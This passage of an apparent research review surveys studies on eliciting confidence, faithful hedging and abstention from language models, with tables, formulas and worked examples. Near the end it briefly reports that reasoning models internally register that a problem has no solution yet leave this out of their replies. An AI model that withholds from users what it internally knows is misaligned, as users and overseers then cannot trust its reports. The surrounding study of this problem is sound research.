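The science summaries are the hardest result to explain this way. The prompt included the source text, so the models had the information they needed, and they were able to write restrained conclusions, because they did so for some abstracts. Asking for accuracy still moved most of them further from the source. The request may have selected the wrong behaviour. Which behaviour it selects seems to depend on the model, since the same request made DeepSeek much worse and Claude 3.5 Sonnet slightly better. A deployer therefore has to test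 the exact wording on the exact model, and test it again when the model changes.

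## Asking a model how confident it is

A model instructed to be honest can still express doubt in any way, or not at all. Asking for a confidence figure is a stricter request, and models readily give one. It is less clear how informative the figure is, and that depends partly on details of the request that people tend to choose without much thought.

### Ways to word the request

A number is easier to use than a phrase because software can compare it with a cutoff and a tester can compute calibration error from it directly. A phrase reads more naturally and can attach to a single claim within a sentence, but the reader has to translate it into a probability. In a survey used in *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025), people took "likely" to mean about 71% on average and "about even" to mean 51%. A model's wording often doesn't match the number it gives. *MetaFaith* compared four models'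 wording with the percentages those models stated and found faithfulness scores (cMFG) of only 0.11 to 0.37.

A user can also ask for several guesses, each with its own probability. Having to list rival answers is meant to make the model less likely to give 95% to one of them. Liu and colleagues tried a four-guess prompt on the same models, and the match between numbers and wording improved to between 0.36 and 0.52. The numbers and words became more consistent, but this doesn't show that either were right.

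The remaining choices are whether to ask for a confidence figure in the same reply as the answer or in a second one, whether to have the model reason first, and whether to use agreement among several sampled answers instead of the stated figure. *REHEARSE* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared these options on the same four models (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 27B, gpt-oss-20B and o3-mini) with academic, trivia and school mathematics questions. The table gives averages over all of them.

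| Format | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| A number in the same reply | 0.635 | 0.311 | 0.641 |
| Share of votes among five samples | 0.605 | 0.296 | 0.678 |
| A second query: is this answer right? | 0.634 | 0.218 | 0.668 |
| Relevant facts and reflection first | 0.700 | 0.221 | 0.683 |
| "Let's think step by step" | 0.778 | 0.166 | 0.692 |

Asking for reasoning gives the best result in every column, partly because it makes the models' answers more accurate. Accuracy rose by 14.3 points and calibration error fell by 14.5. If the models were overconfident throughout, their average stated confidence stayed at about 94% while their accuracy rose toward it. Much of this came from mathematics, where Llama had been answering immediately and went from 13% right to 85%. The two models that reason without being told to, o3-mini and gpt-oss-20B, became slightly worse calibrated with the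 extra instruction. In some cases, reasoning did more than raise accuracy. On trivia, it also lifted Llama's AUROC from 0.650 to 0.733.

A second query removes about a third of the calibration error without changing the answer. It works like P(True), so it suits developers who can read token probabilities. Voting takes five calls per question and mainly improves discrimination. It fails when the samples agree on a wrong answer. On mathematics, for example, Llama's votes had a calibration error of 0.687.

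### The dispute over whether asking is enough

The case for asking a model how confident it is goes back to *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023). Earlier studies had found that pretrained models give well-calibrated token probabilities and that training on human feedback can worsen this calibration. Tian and colleagues had ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude write their confidence as text. On three sets of questions, the written figures were usually better calibrated than the models' token probabilities, often with half the calibration error.

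A month later, *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) reported less encouraging results, with the tested models highly overconfident when they stated their confidence in words. A suitable prompt could greatly reduce calibration error. Predicting which answers were wrong remained difficult, though combining several sampled answers helped.

Both results can be true. Tian and colleagues compared written confidence with an alternative that post-training had damaged, and halving a large error can still leave a large one. Calibration error can also fall without any gain in discrimination, as it did when the imaginary Model A lowered all its figures by thirty points. The objection from Xiong and colleagues matters more to a deployer who wants to know which answers to check.

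The comparison between written and token confidence is also more fragile than it looked in 2023. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) kept the answer and its grade fixed and changed only the context in which they read the token probabilities. This changed the gap between the two kinds of confidence by about the size of the gap itself, and it changed how well the token probabilities ranked the answers. Most of their models were small open ones answering short questions, but in other settings too, it is worth checking a confidence score under the exact prompt that will produce it.

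### The choice of scale

Most requests use a scale from 0 to 100, but Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, found that models mostly use a few of its values. They tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and four open models on general knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions. Each model's three most common values made up between 78% and 92% of its replies. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave a confidence of 100 on 68% of questions and was right on only 79% of those. GPT-5.2 most often gave 95, and was right 85% of the time when it did.

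They then varied the scale and measured how well the ratings separated right answers from wrong ones. Their measure, called meta-d′, takes the share $H$ of right answers that the model rates above a cutoff and the share $F$ of wrong answers that it rates above the same cutoff:

$$\text{meta-}d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F)$$

The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a share into a distance from the mean of the normal curve, in standard deviations. The difference between the two distances is about 1 if 84% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones get a high rating, and 0 if the two shares are equal.

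| Scale | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 1.68 | 1.30 |
| 0 to 10 | 1.75 | 1.40 |
| 0 to 20 | 1.92 | 1.52 |
| 0 to 50 | 1.80 | 1.44 |
| 0 to 100 | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| 60 to 100 | 1.38 | 1.12 |
| 3 to 38 | 1.45 | 0.95 |

The scale from 0 to 20 did best for every model. It also reduced GPT-5.2's calibration error from 0.08 to 0.05 and Gemini's from 0.15 to 0.11. The advantage held when the temperature changed, and telling GPT-5.2 to act as a calibrated forecaster made almost no difference on either scale. Unusual ranges made the ratings worse, and on the scale from 3 to 38, up to 21% of a model's ratings fell clearly outside the permitted range.

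The gain in discrimination is small compared with the difference between the two models, so a new scale is unlikely to fix a poor confidence signal. Some of the gain may come from the cutoffs, which Dai and Wang set at 90% and 95% of each scale. On a scale from 0 to 10, only a 10 counts as high confidence, while on a scale from 0 to 20, both 19 and 20 pass the lower cutoff. Still, the change is easy to make and test.

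### How a model arrives at its figure

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) looked inside Google's open model Gemma 3 27B as it rated its answers to trivia questions. They found that the confidence it stated was connected to how it reached its answers rather than improvised.

They wanted to know whether the model works out its confidence when asked for a rating or has already done so by the end of the answer. Their prompts contained the answer, a line break, the request for a rating, and a colon, after which the model wrote the rating. At each point, the model can use only the text up to that point, so its activations at the line break can't depend on the request that follows.

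The researchers found the direction in the activations that separated confident cases from unconfident ones. Pushing the activations at the line break along that direction raised the later rating, and pushing them the other way lowered it. The effect was strongest in layers 21 to 25 of the network's roughly 62. The same push at the final colon worked best in layers 30 to 35, and at the token just after the line break it had no effect. This order suggests that the signal forms at the line break and reaches the colon later.

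To rule out the possibility that the line break simply carried the content of the answer, the researchers copied its activations from a question with a low rating into one with a high rating. The high rating fell, although the text of the question and answer had not changed. Copying between two questions with equally high ratings produced no such drop.

Finally, they blocked the colon from reading particular parts of the text. Blocking the question and answer changed about 10% of ratings, no more than blocking an irrelevant token, while blocking the line break changed about 21%. The model therefore seems mostly to retrieve a judgement it has already formed, but these effects are modest, so it may also produce its rating in other ways. The main pattern also appeared in Qwen 2.5 7B and in Magistral Small, a reasoning model.

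That judgement reflects more than token probabilities. Six measures based on the probabilities of the answer's tokens explained 10% of the variation in Gemma's ratings, while the activations at the line break explained 38%. But Gemma's stated confidence had a lower AUROC (0.71) than the average log-probability of the answer's tokens (0.75).

On this account, a request that comes after the answer can change how the model reports its confidence, but not the judgement it already made at the line break. The clustering of ratings probably arises at the reporting stage. Dai and Wang examined the probabilities that two open models gave to each possible number just before writing one. Multiples of five received 92% to 94% of the probability among the leading candidates on the scale from 0 to 100, and 67% to 70% on the scale from 0 to 20. Dai and Wang attribute this to how often round numbers appear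 in training text.

A preference for round numbers explains why a model writes 95 instead of 93, but not why its figures are so high. The high figures were partly justified, since the models answered 68% to 81% of the questions correctly. But accuracy can't fully explain them, because Wang and colleagues found the same high values on wrong answers, and the cluster persisted even through training that penalized it. It is still unclear why models default to such high figures.

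### Doubt expressed in words

Many deployers would rather have the model write "probably" where it is unsure than give a percentage in every reply. In 2024, Yona, Aharoni and Geva tried to get models to do this through prompting. Their best cMFG scores were 0.63 for GPT-4 and 0.70 for Gemini Ultra. The prompts added hedges, but often to answers the models were confident in.

*MetaFaith* is a much larger study of the same problem, with 16 models and 10 datasets ranging from obscure trivia to mathematics. It uses the same faithfulness score, 1 minus the average gap between decisiveness and intrinsic confidence, with Gemini 2.0 Flash as the judge.

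Intrinsic confidence again comes from 20 further replies, but the researchers allow for replies that leave a claim open. They score a reply 1 if it supports the claim, 0 if it contradicts it, and one half if it doesn't settle it. Intrinsic confidence in the claim is the average of the 20 scores.

Suppose a model writes, "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw, probably in 1865." All 20 further replies say Warsaw, so confidence in that claim is 1. The sentence states it flatly, so its decisiveness is also 1 and the gap is 0. For the year, nine replies say 1865, nine give another year and two give none, so confidence is (9 + 1) ÷ 20 = 0.50. If readers take "probably" to mean 0.69, the gap is 0.19. The score for the sentence is:

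$$F = 1 - \frac{0 + 0.19}{2} = 0.905$$

Without the word "probably", the gap for the year would be 0.50 and the sentence would score 0.75. Averaging over claims therefore reduces the penalty for an unhedged guess when it shares a sentence with a solid fact. Curie was born in 1867, which does not affect either score.

Without any instruction about uncertainty, the 16 models had average cMFG scores between 0.36 and 0.54, and most answered firmly whatever their intrinsic confidence. A model that is always firm would score 0.5, which Liu and colleagues describe as the level of random decisiveness. But a model that chose its firmness uniformly at random would score about 0.67, because two independent random numbers between 0 and 1 differ by a third on average.

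The researchers then added one of four ordinary instructions, such as a request to hedge precisely when uncertain or to convey confidence "as a human would". Adding one raised a model's average score by up to 0.2. The four instructions helped about equally when averaged over all models, but their effects varied by model. OLMo 2 7B scored 0.46 with the plain request to hedge and 0.56 with the "human" wording, while GPT-4o mini did slightly better with the plain one. Even with such instructions, how firmly most models worded their answers was only weakly related to their intrinsic confidence.

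None of the twelve more elaborate strategies scored more than 0.08 above the plain request. The better ones included step-by-step instructions and worked examples with reasoning. Giving the model a shy personality lowered the scores of Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o mini, perhaps because a shy speaker would hedge everything.

### What the metacognitive prompts add

The study's own method draws on metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own thinking. The researchers give a language model a master prompt that asks it to write ten system prompts using a chosen strategy. One strategy is to tell the model to reflect on its confidence before answering. Another is to describe the model as having "high metacognitive sensitivity", meaning it can accurately detect how sure it is. The most successful strategy combines that description with a list of phrases and the probabilities people attach to them,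 from "almost certain" (0.92) to "almost no chance" (0.07).

GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet each wrote ten prompts per strategy, and the results hardly varied between prompts. In the main test, with 14 models, average scores rose to between 0.63 and 0.69. Changes in accuracy ranged from −4 to +8 points.

The reported improvement of "up to 61%" is the best case. It matches the result for Tulu 3 70B, an open model whose score rose from 0.39 with the plain request to hedge to 0.63 with the metacognitive prompts. Across models, the gain over the plain request ranged from 0.07 to 0.24. Over half of Gemini 2.0 Flash's gain came from one dataset on detecting hallucinations, where its score rose from 0.00 to 0.68. A score of zero would mean that wording and intrinsic confidence were at opposite extremes on every answer. That is hard to believe for yes-or-no questions, so the zero may come from a flaw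 in the measurement.

The human win rate of 83% is also for the metacognitive prompts against the plain request to hedge. For each of 120 questions, three graduate students who work on language models compared three replies from each version and chose the set that conveyed confidence in a more helpful and reliable way. Ties did not count as wins. The students agreed closely with one another, but they did not see the measured confidence. The result therefore shows that the hedges looked better to experts, and is weaker evidence that they matched the model's confidence.

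A further test removed the description of metacognition and kept only the list of phrases. On PopQA, the list alone produced between about half and three quarters of the gain, depending on the model. The description alone worked nearly as well as the two together. The list has an advantage in this test that it might not have elsewhere, because a model that copies from it uses phrases from the same survey the researchers used to check their judge model.

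It is also unclear from the scores what improved. None of the 14 averages reaches 0.75, the score a model gets by hedging every answer at 50%. The main evaluation reports cMFG and accuracy, neither of which shows whether the added hedges were in the less certain answers. Yona, Geva and Matias report that current leading models score 0.5 to 0.7, so the problem persists in models newer than those in the study. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) instead trains models to express their uncertainty faithfully.

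### When calibration and faithful hedging conflict

Improving a model's calibration can make its hedging less faithful, because calibration compares the model's stated confidence with how often it is right, while faithfulness compares it with how consistent its answers are. The model described earlier got only 60 of 100 questions right, though its samples agreed 19 times in 20. If it answers firmly, its faithfulness is 0.95 and its calibration error is 0.40. If it says "60%" each time, its calibration error drops to zero, but its faithfulness drops to 0.65.

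Liu and colleagues found large conflicts of this kind when they combined the plain request to hedge with established calibration methods. Without those methods, four models scored between 0.51 and 0.62 on four datasets. A prompt that has the model gather facts and reflect lowered the scores to between 0.17 and 0.29. SAR, a method that estimates uncertainty from the more relevant tokens, lowered them to between 0.10 and 0.17. SAR doesn't rewrite replies, so the scores presumably fell because the same wording was compared with a different confidence figure. Temperature scaling, which adjusts all of a model's probabilities by one fitted constant, raised the score in half of the cases. The evidence for a general conflict is therefore weaker than the two large drops suggest, though the arithmetic of the example still holds.

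The 60% is more useful to a user deciding whether to rely on an answer. But an ordinary prompt contains no information that the model gets 40% of such questions wrong. The model can draw on some indication of how consistently it answers, but it has no record of how often its answers were right.

### Giving the model its own record

*REHEARSE* tests whether a prompt can supply that record. Before the real questions, the model plays a 50-round game with multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA. In each round it picks one of $k$ options, states a confidence $c$ and receives a score:

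$$s_{\text{right}} = \log_2(kc), \qquad s_{\text{wrong}} = \log_2\!\left(\frac{k(1-c)}{k-1}\right)$$

With four options, guessing at 25% confidence earns zero. The game multiplies scores by 30, so at 90% confidence a right answer earns 55 points and a wrong one loses 87. At 99%, a right answer earns 60 and a wrong one loses 187. The scoring rule is proper, like the Brier score. The researchers then insert a round-by-round account of the game before each new question, with running totals and a label such as "OVERCONFIDENT", and add "Let's think step by step."

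The full method reduced average calibration error by 58%, from 0.311 to 0.130. Reasoning without the record lowered it to 0.166, about four fifths of the full improvement. The next table shows the effect of the record without the request to reason.

| Model | ECE without record | ECE with record | AUROC without | AUROC with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.534 | 0.474 | 0.565 | 0.606 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.452 | 0.412 | 0.558 | 0.651 |
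| gpt-oss-20B | 0.159 | 0.149 | 0.721 | 0.692 |
| o3-mini | 0.101 | 0.080 | 0.720 | 0.684 |

Every model became somewhat better calibrated, which fits a general drop in confidence of about four points. Discrimination improved in the two models that had been close to chance and got worse in the two that reason by default. For those last two, the record worked much like the instruction to "be less confident", moving average confidence in the right direction but making the individual confidence figures less informative. Llama and Gemma seem to have gained more than a general drop in confidence, but they remained badly overconfident.

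The details of the game mattered little. With Llama on mathematics, ten rounds gave a lower calibration error than fifty, and on academic questions a hundred rounds gave a higher one. Fang and colleagues also tried a simpler rule that adds or subtracts the same amount for a given confidence. They call it strictly proper, but it isn't, because the best strategy is to claim maximum confidence whenever an answer is more likely right than wrong. Calibration error still differed by only 0.011 on average between the two rules, so the models were evidently not working out the best strategy from the scores.

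A deployer can build such a record from any set of questions with known answers, so the method needs graded data but no retraining. It is unclear whether the models learn from the history itself, because the experiments don't compare it with another model's record or with a single sentence telling the model that it is usually overconfident. If either worked as well, the record would be serving only as a general instruction.

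## Telling a model when to say "I don't know"

When a model reports its confidence, the reader has to decide what to do with a doubtful answer. Many deployers would rather have the model withhold it. They usually write some version of "say 'I don't know' if you are unsure", which doesn't specify how unsure the model has to be. Models respond to it very differently. When Zong and colleagues gave this instruction on PopQA, GPT-5 mini answered 29% of the questions, Llama 3 8B almost none, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 70%.

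A more precise instruction states the penalty for a wrong answer, or tells the model to answer only if its probability of being right is above a given threshold. Such instructions change how often models abstain, but whether models use the specific number is much less certain.

### From a penalty to a threshold

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses $L$ points and abstaining scores 0. If the model's answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected score for giving it is:

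$$p - (1-p)L$$

Answering pays when this is above zero, which happens when $p$ is above the confidence threshold $t$:

$$t = \frac{L}{1+L}$$

A penalty of 1 gives a threshold of 50%, a penalty of 3 gives 75%, and a penalty of 9 gives 90%. With no penalty the threshold is zero, so scoring by accuracy alone rewards guessing.

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3, and abstaining earns 0. An answer with a 60% chance of being right has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, so the model should abstain. An answer with an 80% chance has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = +0.2, so the model should give it.

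The same rule can be written as a reward for abstaining. A right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0 and abstaining earns the threshold, $t$. At a threshold of 75%, the answer with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.60 on average and abstaining earns 0.75, so abstaining is still the better choice. Kalai and colleagues mostly used this version in their prompts because they find the incentive easier to understand. In general, if a right answer earns $a$, a wrong one loses $b$ and abstaining earns $g$, the threshold is $(b+g)/(a+b)$.

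A deployer can estimate $L$ from the consequences of each outcome. If, compared with passing a customer's question to staff, a wrong answer costs nine times as much as a right one saves, the threshold is 90%.

### Stating the threshold to frontier models

In February 2026, Kalai and his coauthors asked Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 the SimpleQA questions. In a bracketed line after each question, they told the model to abstain if its probability of being right was below a given threshold, and stated the credit for abstaining. They used thresholds of 0%, 50%, 75% and 90%, and at 0% they told the model never to abstain.

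They also tried the consistency check that abstains when two answers from the same model disagree. The table gives average scores with a penalty of 1. Abstaining on every question would score 0.

| | No rule | Rule stated | Consistency check | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

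Stating the rule helped every model. Without it, GPT-5 answered 49% of the questions correctly and about 44% wrongly, for a score of 0.05. The rule raised that score to 0.18. The consistency check helped GPT-5 and Gemini more than the rule did, but it required three calls per question. All four models scored highest with both.

All four models abstained more as the threshold rose. But at penalties of $L = 3$ and $L = 9$, each scored below zero, which is worse than abstaining on every question. The average score is the coverage multiplied by $a - (1-a)L$, where $a$ is the accuracy on answered questions, and it is negative only if $a$ is below the threshold. So when told to answer only if it was at least 75% likely to be right, each model was right on fewer than 75% of the questions it answered.

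Kalai and colleagues call this strong overconfidence, which is the most likely explanation. But the scores alone can't rule out that the models estimated their uncertainty reasonably well and didn't use those estimates when answering.

GPT-5's rise from 0.05 to 0.18 is also weaker evidence than it looks that the model uses the number it is given. The rise followed the addition of a line that both mentions abstaining and gives a number, and the mention alone might have caused it. These models also abstained more at 90% than at 50%, which is better evidence that they use the number because only the figures in the line had changed.

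### Payoffs, confidence and norms in one prompt

Zong and colleagues' method, I-CALM, requires the model to state its confidence. The prompt tells the model that a right answer scores +1, a wrong one −1 and "I don't know" +0.4, which makes the confidence threshold for answering (1 + 0.4) ÷ (1 + 1) = 70%. It also lists five short norms about truthfulness, humility, evidence, responsibility and clarity.

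The table compares this prompt with the plain "I don't know" instruction. It also includes a software cutoff on the model's stated confidence, set so that coverage matches the combined prompt's. $J$ is the targeting score from the two-stage check, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Model | Method | Coverage | Wrong among answered | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | Plain instruction | 29% | 22% | 0.35 |
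| | Combined prompt | 56% | 36% | 0.44 |
| | Cutoff on confidence | 56% | 32% | 0.48 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Plain instruction | 70% | 33% | 0.31 |
| | Combined prompt | 71% | 32% | 0.38 |
| | Cutoff on confidence | 71% | 33% | 0.33 |
| Llama 3 8B | Plain instruction | 0.2% | 12% | 0.01 |
| | Combined prompt | 45% | 52% | 0.49 |
| | Cutoff on confidence | 45% | 57% | 0.28 |

The combined prompt targeted abstention better than the plain instruction in all three models, and it stopped Llama from declining nearly every question. It beat the cutoff less consistently. Zong and colleagues report that $J$ improved by 28.7% on average, but it fell 8% for GPT-5 mini and rose 16% for Gemini and 78% for Llama.

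The models also didn't follow the payoffs. A model that always abstained would earn 0.40 per question. GPT-5 mini earned about 0.34 with the combined prompt, because only 64% of its answers were right, below the 70% threshold. Under the plain instruction, 78% of its answers were right, and it would have earned about 0.45 by the same payoffs. The combined prompt made the abstentions more selective, but the model still answered too often for the stated payoffs.

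With GPT-5 mini, removing only the payoffs raised coverage from 56% to 76% and lowered $J$ from 0.44 to 0.33. Removing only the norms raised coverage to 68% and lowered $J$ to 0.38. Removing only the confidence request lowered coverage to 25% and $J$ to 0.30. Zong and colleagues conclude that rating its own answers keeps the model from declining too broadly. Another possibility is that asking for a confidence figure to go with an answer simply encourages the model to answer.

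The full prompt had the highest $J$ in 14 of the 15 combinations of model and question set. For Gemini and Llama on PopQA, the norms brought the largest single improvement. The share of wrong answers changed little when forced guesses were included, as expected from a prompt that adds no knowledge.

The researchers then multiplied each payoff by 100, one at a time, apparently without the norms. The coverage figures below follow from the error and retention rates they report.

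| Payoffs (right, wrong, abstain) | Correct threshold | Coverage | Wrong among answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1, −1, +0.4 | 70% | about 69% | 41.8% |
| +100, −1, +0.4 | 1.4% | about 75% | 44.5% |
| +1, −100, +0.4 | 99.4% | about 69% | 42.5% |
| +1, −1, +40 | never answer | about 43% | 28.5% |

A penalty of 100 points made practically no difference to how often GPT-5 mini answered, though it should have stopped the model from answering almost anything. A reward of 40 points for abstaining lowered coverage, but the model still answered 43% of the questions, even though an answer could earn at most 1 point.

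### Whether models can do the calculation

*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* reports that ten models, including GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2, were similarly insensitive to penalties. The test, RiskEval, scored abstaining at 0 and varied the penalty for a wrong answer from 0.1 to 100, which raises the confidence a model should have before answering from 9% to 99%.

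The mismatch was plainest on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, at penalties of 10 or more. GPT-5 nano's stated confidence averaged 51%, while the threshold for answering was at least 91%. Its decisions to answer or abstain matched its stated confidence only 19% of the time. When the researchers afterwards applied the threshold to the stated confidences, GPT-5 nano's score rose from −0.688 to −0.004 on a scale that divides the points by $1+L$. All ten models improved, but none scored above zero, so always abstaining, which scores zero, would still have been better.

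The RiskEval prompt may have encouraged answering, since it allowed the model to abstain and then asked for its "best answer". A second version told the model to abstain if it was not confident enough, but this changed very little. Neither version stated the threshold, so the model had to work out that answering requires 91% confidence when the penalty is 10.

In *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025) tested whether that calculation was the obstacle. They gave models multiple-choice questions with stated payoffs. In one setting, a right answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, so refusing was always best. On hard science questions, the models refused only 6% to 42% of the time. When the researchers replaced the questions with a blind gamble that had the same payoffs, the models refused 93% to 99% of the time. The models could compare the payoffs, but mostly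 failed to do so while also answering a question.

Splitting the work over three calls helped. The model answered in the first call, rated its confidence in the second, and used that confidence and the payoffs to decide whether to answer in the third. With a penalty of 8, the average score of six models on the science questions rose from −3.47 to −1.31. Listing the same steps in a single prompt raised it only to −3.43. Two early reasoning models also needed the separate calls. DeepSeek-R1 went from −1.41 to −0.23 and o3-mini from −1.74 to −0.52. These scores are still below zero, so the models were still not worth consulting at those stakes.

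Models were better calibrated when they rated their confidence after being shown only the letter of their answer than when they were also shown their reasoning, and their final scores were better in 10 of 12 comparisons. At low stakes, the separate calls lowered scores because the models kept refusing questions on which even a random guess would have gained points on average. Wu and colleagues recommend leaving out the option to refuse in such cases.

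The models in that study date from 2024 and early 2025. *When Should LLMs Abstain?* (Şenol, 2026) tested a related method on eleven models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude 5 Sonnet, with the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA. The model lists the information it needs, then rates its support for each item, and answers only if the average rating reaches a threshold. With a 90% threshold, the models answered 87.6% of the questions and got 8.9% of all questions wrong, compared with 13.1% when they had to answer every question.

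Raising the threshold from 50% to 80% lowered coverage only from 94.5% to 93.7%. Most of the drop in coverage came between thresholds of 80% and 90%, probably because the ratings cluster near the top of the scale, as models' confidence figures usually do. At the highest threshold, about 69% of abstentions replaced a correct answer. With random abstention, that figure would have been about 87%, so the ratings helped only slightly.

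### Naming the reply or changing the number

A rule such as "abstain below 75%" both mentions abstention and sets a threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, separated the effects of the two. Moon tested four open model families with 3 to 8 billion parameters (OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3), each at three stages of post-training, for a total of 12 checkpoints. The 500 short questions came from PopQA and a trivia set.

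The prompts used Kalai and colleagues' bracketed line. In half of the conditions, Moon also added the line "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table gives the average share of questions on which the checkpoints abstained.

| | No rule | $t$ = 0.5 | $t$ = 0.75 | $t$ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the added line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the added line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

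At a confidence threshold of 0.75, adding a line that told the model what to reply when abstaining raised abstention from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points with that line and by 5.5 points without it. A model that followed the threshold rule would have abstained at least as often at 0.9 as at 0.5.

With the added line, abstention had little room to rise above 93%, but without the line it had plenty of room and still fell. In four other open models, abstention with the line stayed between 38% and 66%, which also left room to rise, but it rose by at most 3.4 points.

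A better objection is that a model which gives nearly every answer less than a 50% chance of being correct would be right to abstain at all three thresholds. Moon accepts that this mostly fits the flat results with the added line. But it can't explain the results without the line, where the checkpoints declined some questions at a lower threshold and answered them at a higher one. This happened on 13.5% of questions on average, and on 40% in one checkpoint. No fixed estimate could produce both decisions, though the stated threshold might have shifted the model's estimate.

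With the added line, the models answered only 7% to 9% of the questions, but 81% to 84% of those answers were right, compared with 47% when they had to answer everything, so they were not declining at random. At a threshold of 0.75, though, they withheld roughly five out of every six answers they could have got right.

Paraphrasing also mattered more than the number. Moon kept the threshold at 0.75 and changed the rest of the prompt:

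| Wording | Abstention |
|---|---|
| Permission to say "I don't know", with no threshold | 55% |
| Threshold, the reply "I don't know" and the points for each outcome | 35% |
| Points for each outcome, with a penalty for mistakes | 24% |
| Kalai and colleagues' line | 20% |
| "Only answer if you are more than 75% sure", otherwise abstain | 10% |
| Kalai and colleagues' line, with a request for a short reply | 9% |

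Models abstained most when the prompt simply allowed them to say "I don't know" and gave no numerical threshold. A deployer who tested only one wording of the 75% threshold could conclude that it makes small models decline a third of all questions or a tenth, depending on the wording.

### Supplying the probability

The checkpoints might have failed to apply the threshold because they had no usable estimate of the probability that their answer was correct. Moon therefore put that probability in the prompt, along with the question, the model's own answer and the rule, and asked the model whether to give the answer or abstain.

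If the stated probability is 0.7, a model that follows the rule gives the answer at a threshold of 0.5 and withholds it at 0.9. Moon measured how much the probability of giving the answer fell between those thresholds, and subtracted the change in cases where the decision should stay the same. The checkpoints averaged 0.037 on this measure, where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following the rule perfectly.

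When Moon removed the question and the answer and left only the numbers, the average rose to 0.18, which matches Wu and colleagues' finding that models handle a bare gamble better. The Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 checkpoints relied about as much on their own judgement of the answer as on the probability they were given. OLMo 3 relied almost entirely on the given probability but still barely responded to the threshold.

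Two larger open models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, did much better when the prompt supplied the probabilities, scoring 0.46 and 0.31. With the "I abstain" line, though, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased their abstention by only 3.4 and 2.6 points. Evidently, a model that can apply a threshold to a number in the prompt won't necessarily apply it to its own uncertainty.

### Whether confidence drives abstention

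If the stated number has so little influence, something else must determine which questions a model declines. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) argue that it is the model's confidence. Kumaran also led the study of how Gemma rates its answers.

The researchers turned SimpleQA questions into multiple-choice questions with four options and measured each model's confidence in its choice from the probabilities of the answer tokens. They later asked the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain, which GPT-4o chose 56.6% of the time. Its earlier confidence predicted when it would abstain far better than the question's difficulty or topic did. A ten-point increase in confidence made abstention about 12 points less likely, and at 77% confidence GPT-4o was equally likely to answer or abstain.

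This doesn't mean GPT-4o abstained on the right questions. It got 63.7% of all questions right when it had to choose, and 69.1% of the questions it answered when it could abstain. If we treat its first choices as the forced guesses, $J$ is only about 0.1. The prompt also warned, falsely, that some questions might have no correct option, so some abstentions may have meant "none of these" instead of "I don't know".

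To test whether confidence affects abstention, the researchers shifted the activations of Gemma 3 27B along a direction that separated confident from unconfident cases. The model abstained on 28.2% of questions without a shift, 66.5% when shifted towards low confidence, and 7.0% when shifted towards high confidence. The effect is large, but the researchers chose the confident cases by how far the best option's probability exceeded that of abstaining. The direction therefore partly reflects the inclination to abstain, and the shift may have acted on that inclination as well as on confidence.

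They then stated thresholds from 0% to 100%. Abstention rose with the threshold in GPT-4o, though gradually and with a strong bias towards abstaining. Their fitted model puts the threshold at which GPT-4o is equally likely to answer or abstain at

$$T_{50} \approx 1.8 \times \text{confidence} - 97.6$$

with both in per cent. At 80% confidence this gives 46%. A model that followed the instruction would answer at any threshold below 80%, but GPT-4o was already abstaining half of the time at 46%. Moon notes that it abstained on 47% of the questions even at a threshold of 10%.

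The wording of the choice may explain some of this caution. Abstaining meant asking for advice from an "oracle", a model that always answers correctly, which makes abstaining sound like the better option. The wording also affected how often Gemma abstained. With GPT-4o's prompt, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. Kumaran and colleagues generated 20 paraphrases and used the one that made Gemma abstain on every question at a threshold of 100%.

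This fits with RiskEval better than the two titles suggest, because a model's confidence can influence which questions it declines even if it declines far too many or far too few for the stated stakes.

### Questions that nobody can answer

All of these experiments used questions with known answers. Users also ask questions that rest on a false premise, leave out necessary details or concern something nobody knows. Even a well-informed model should not give a definite answer to those questions.

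Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, tested 20 models on 20 sets of such questions. Larger models were hardly better at declining. Training models to reason made them 24% worse at it on average, even in mathematics and science, which this training covers. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models register internally that a problem has no solution, but their replies leave this out.

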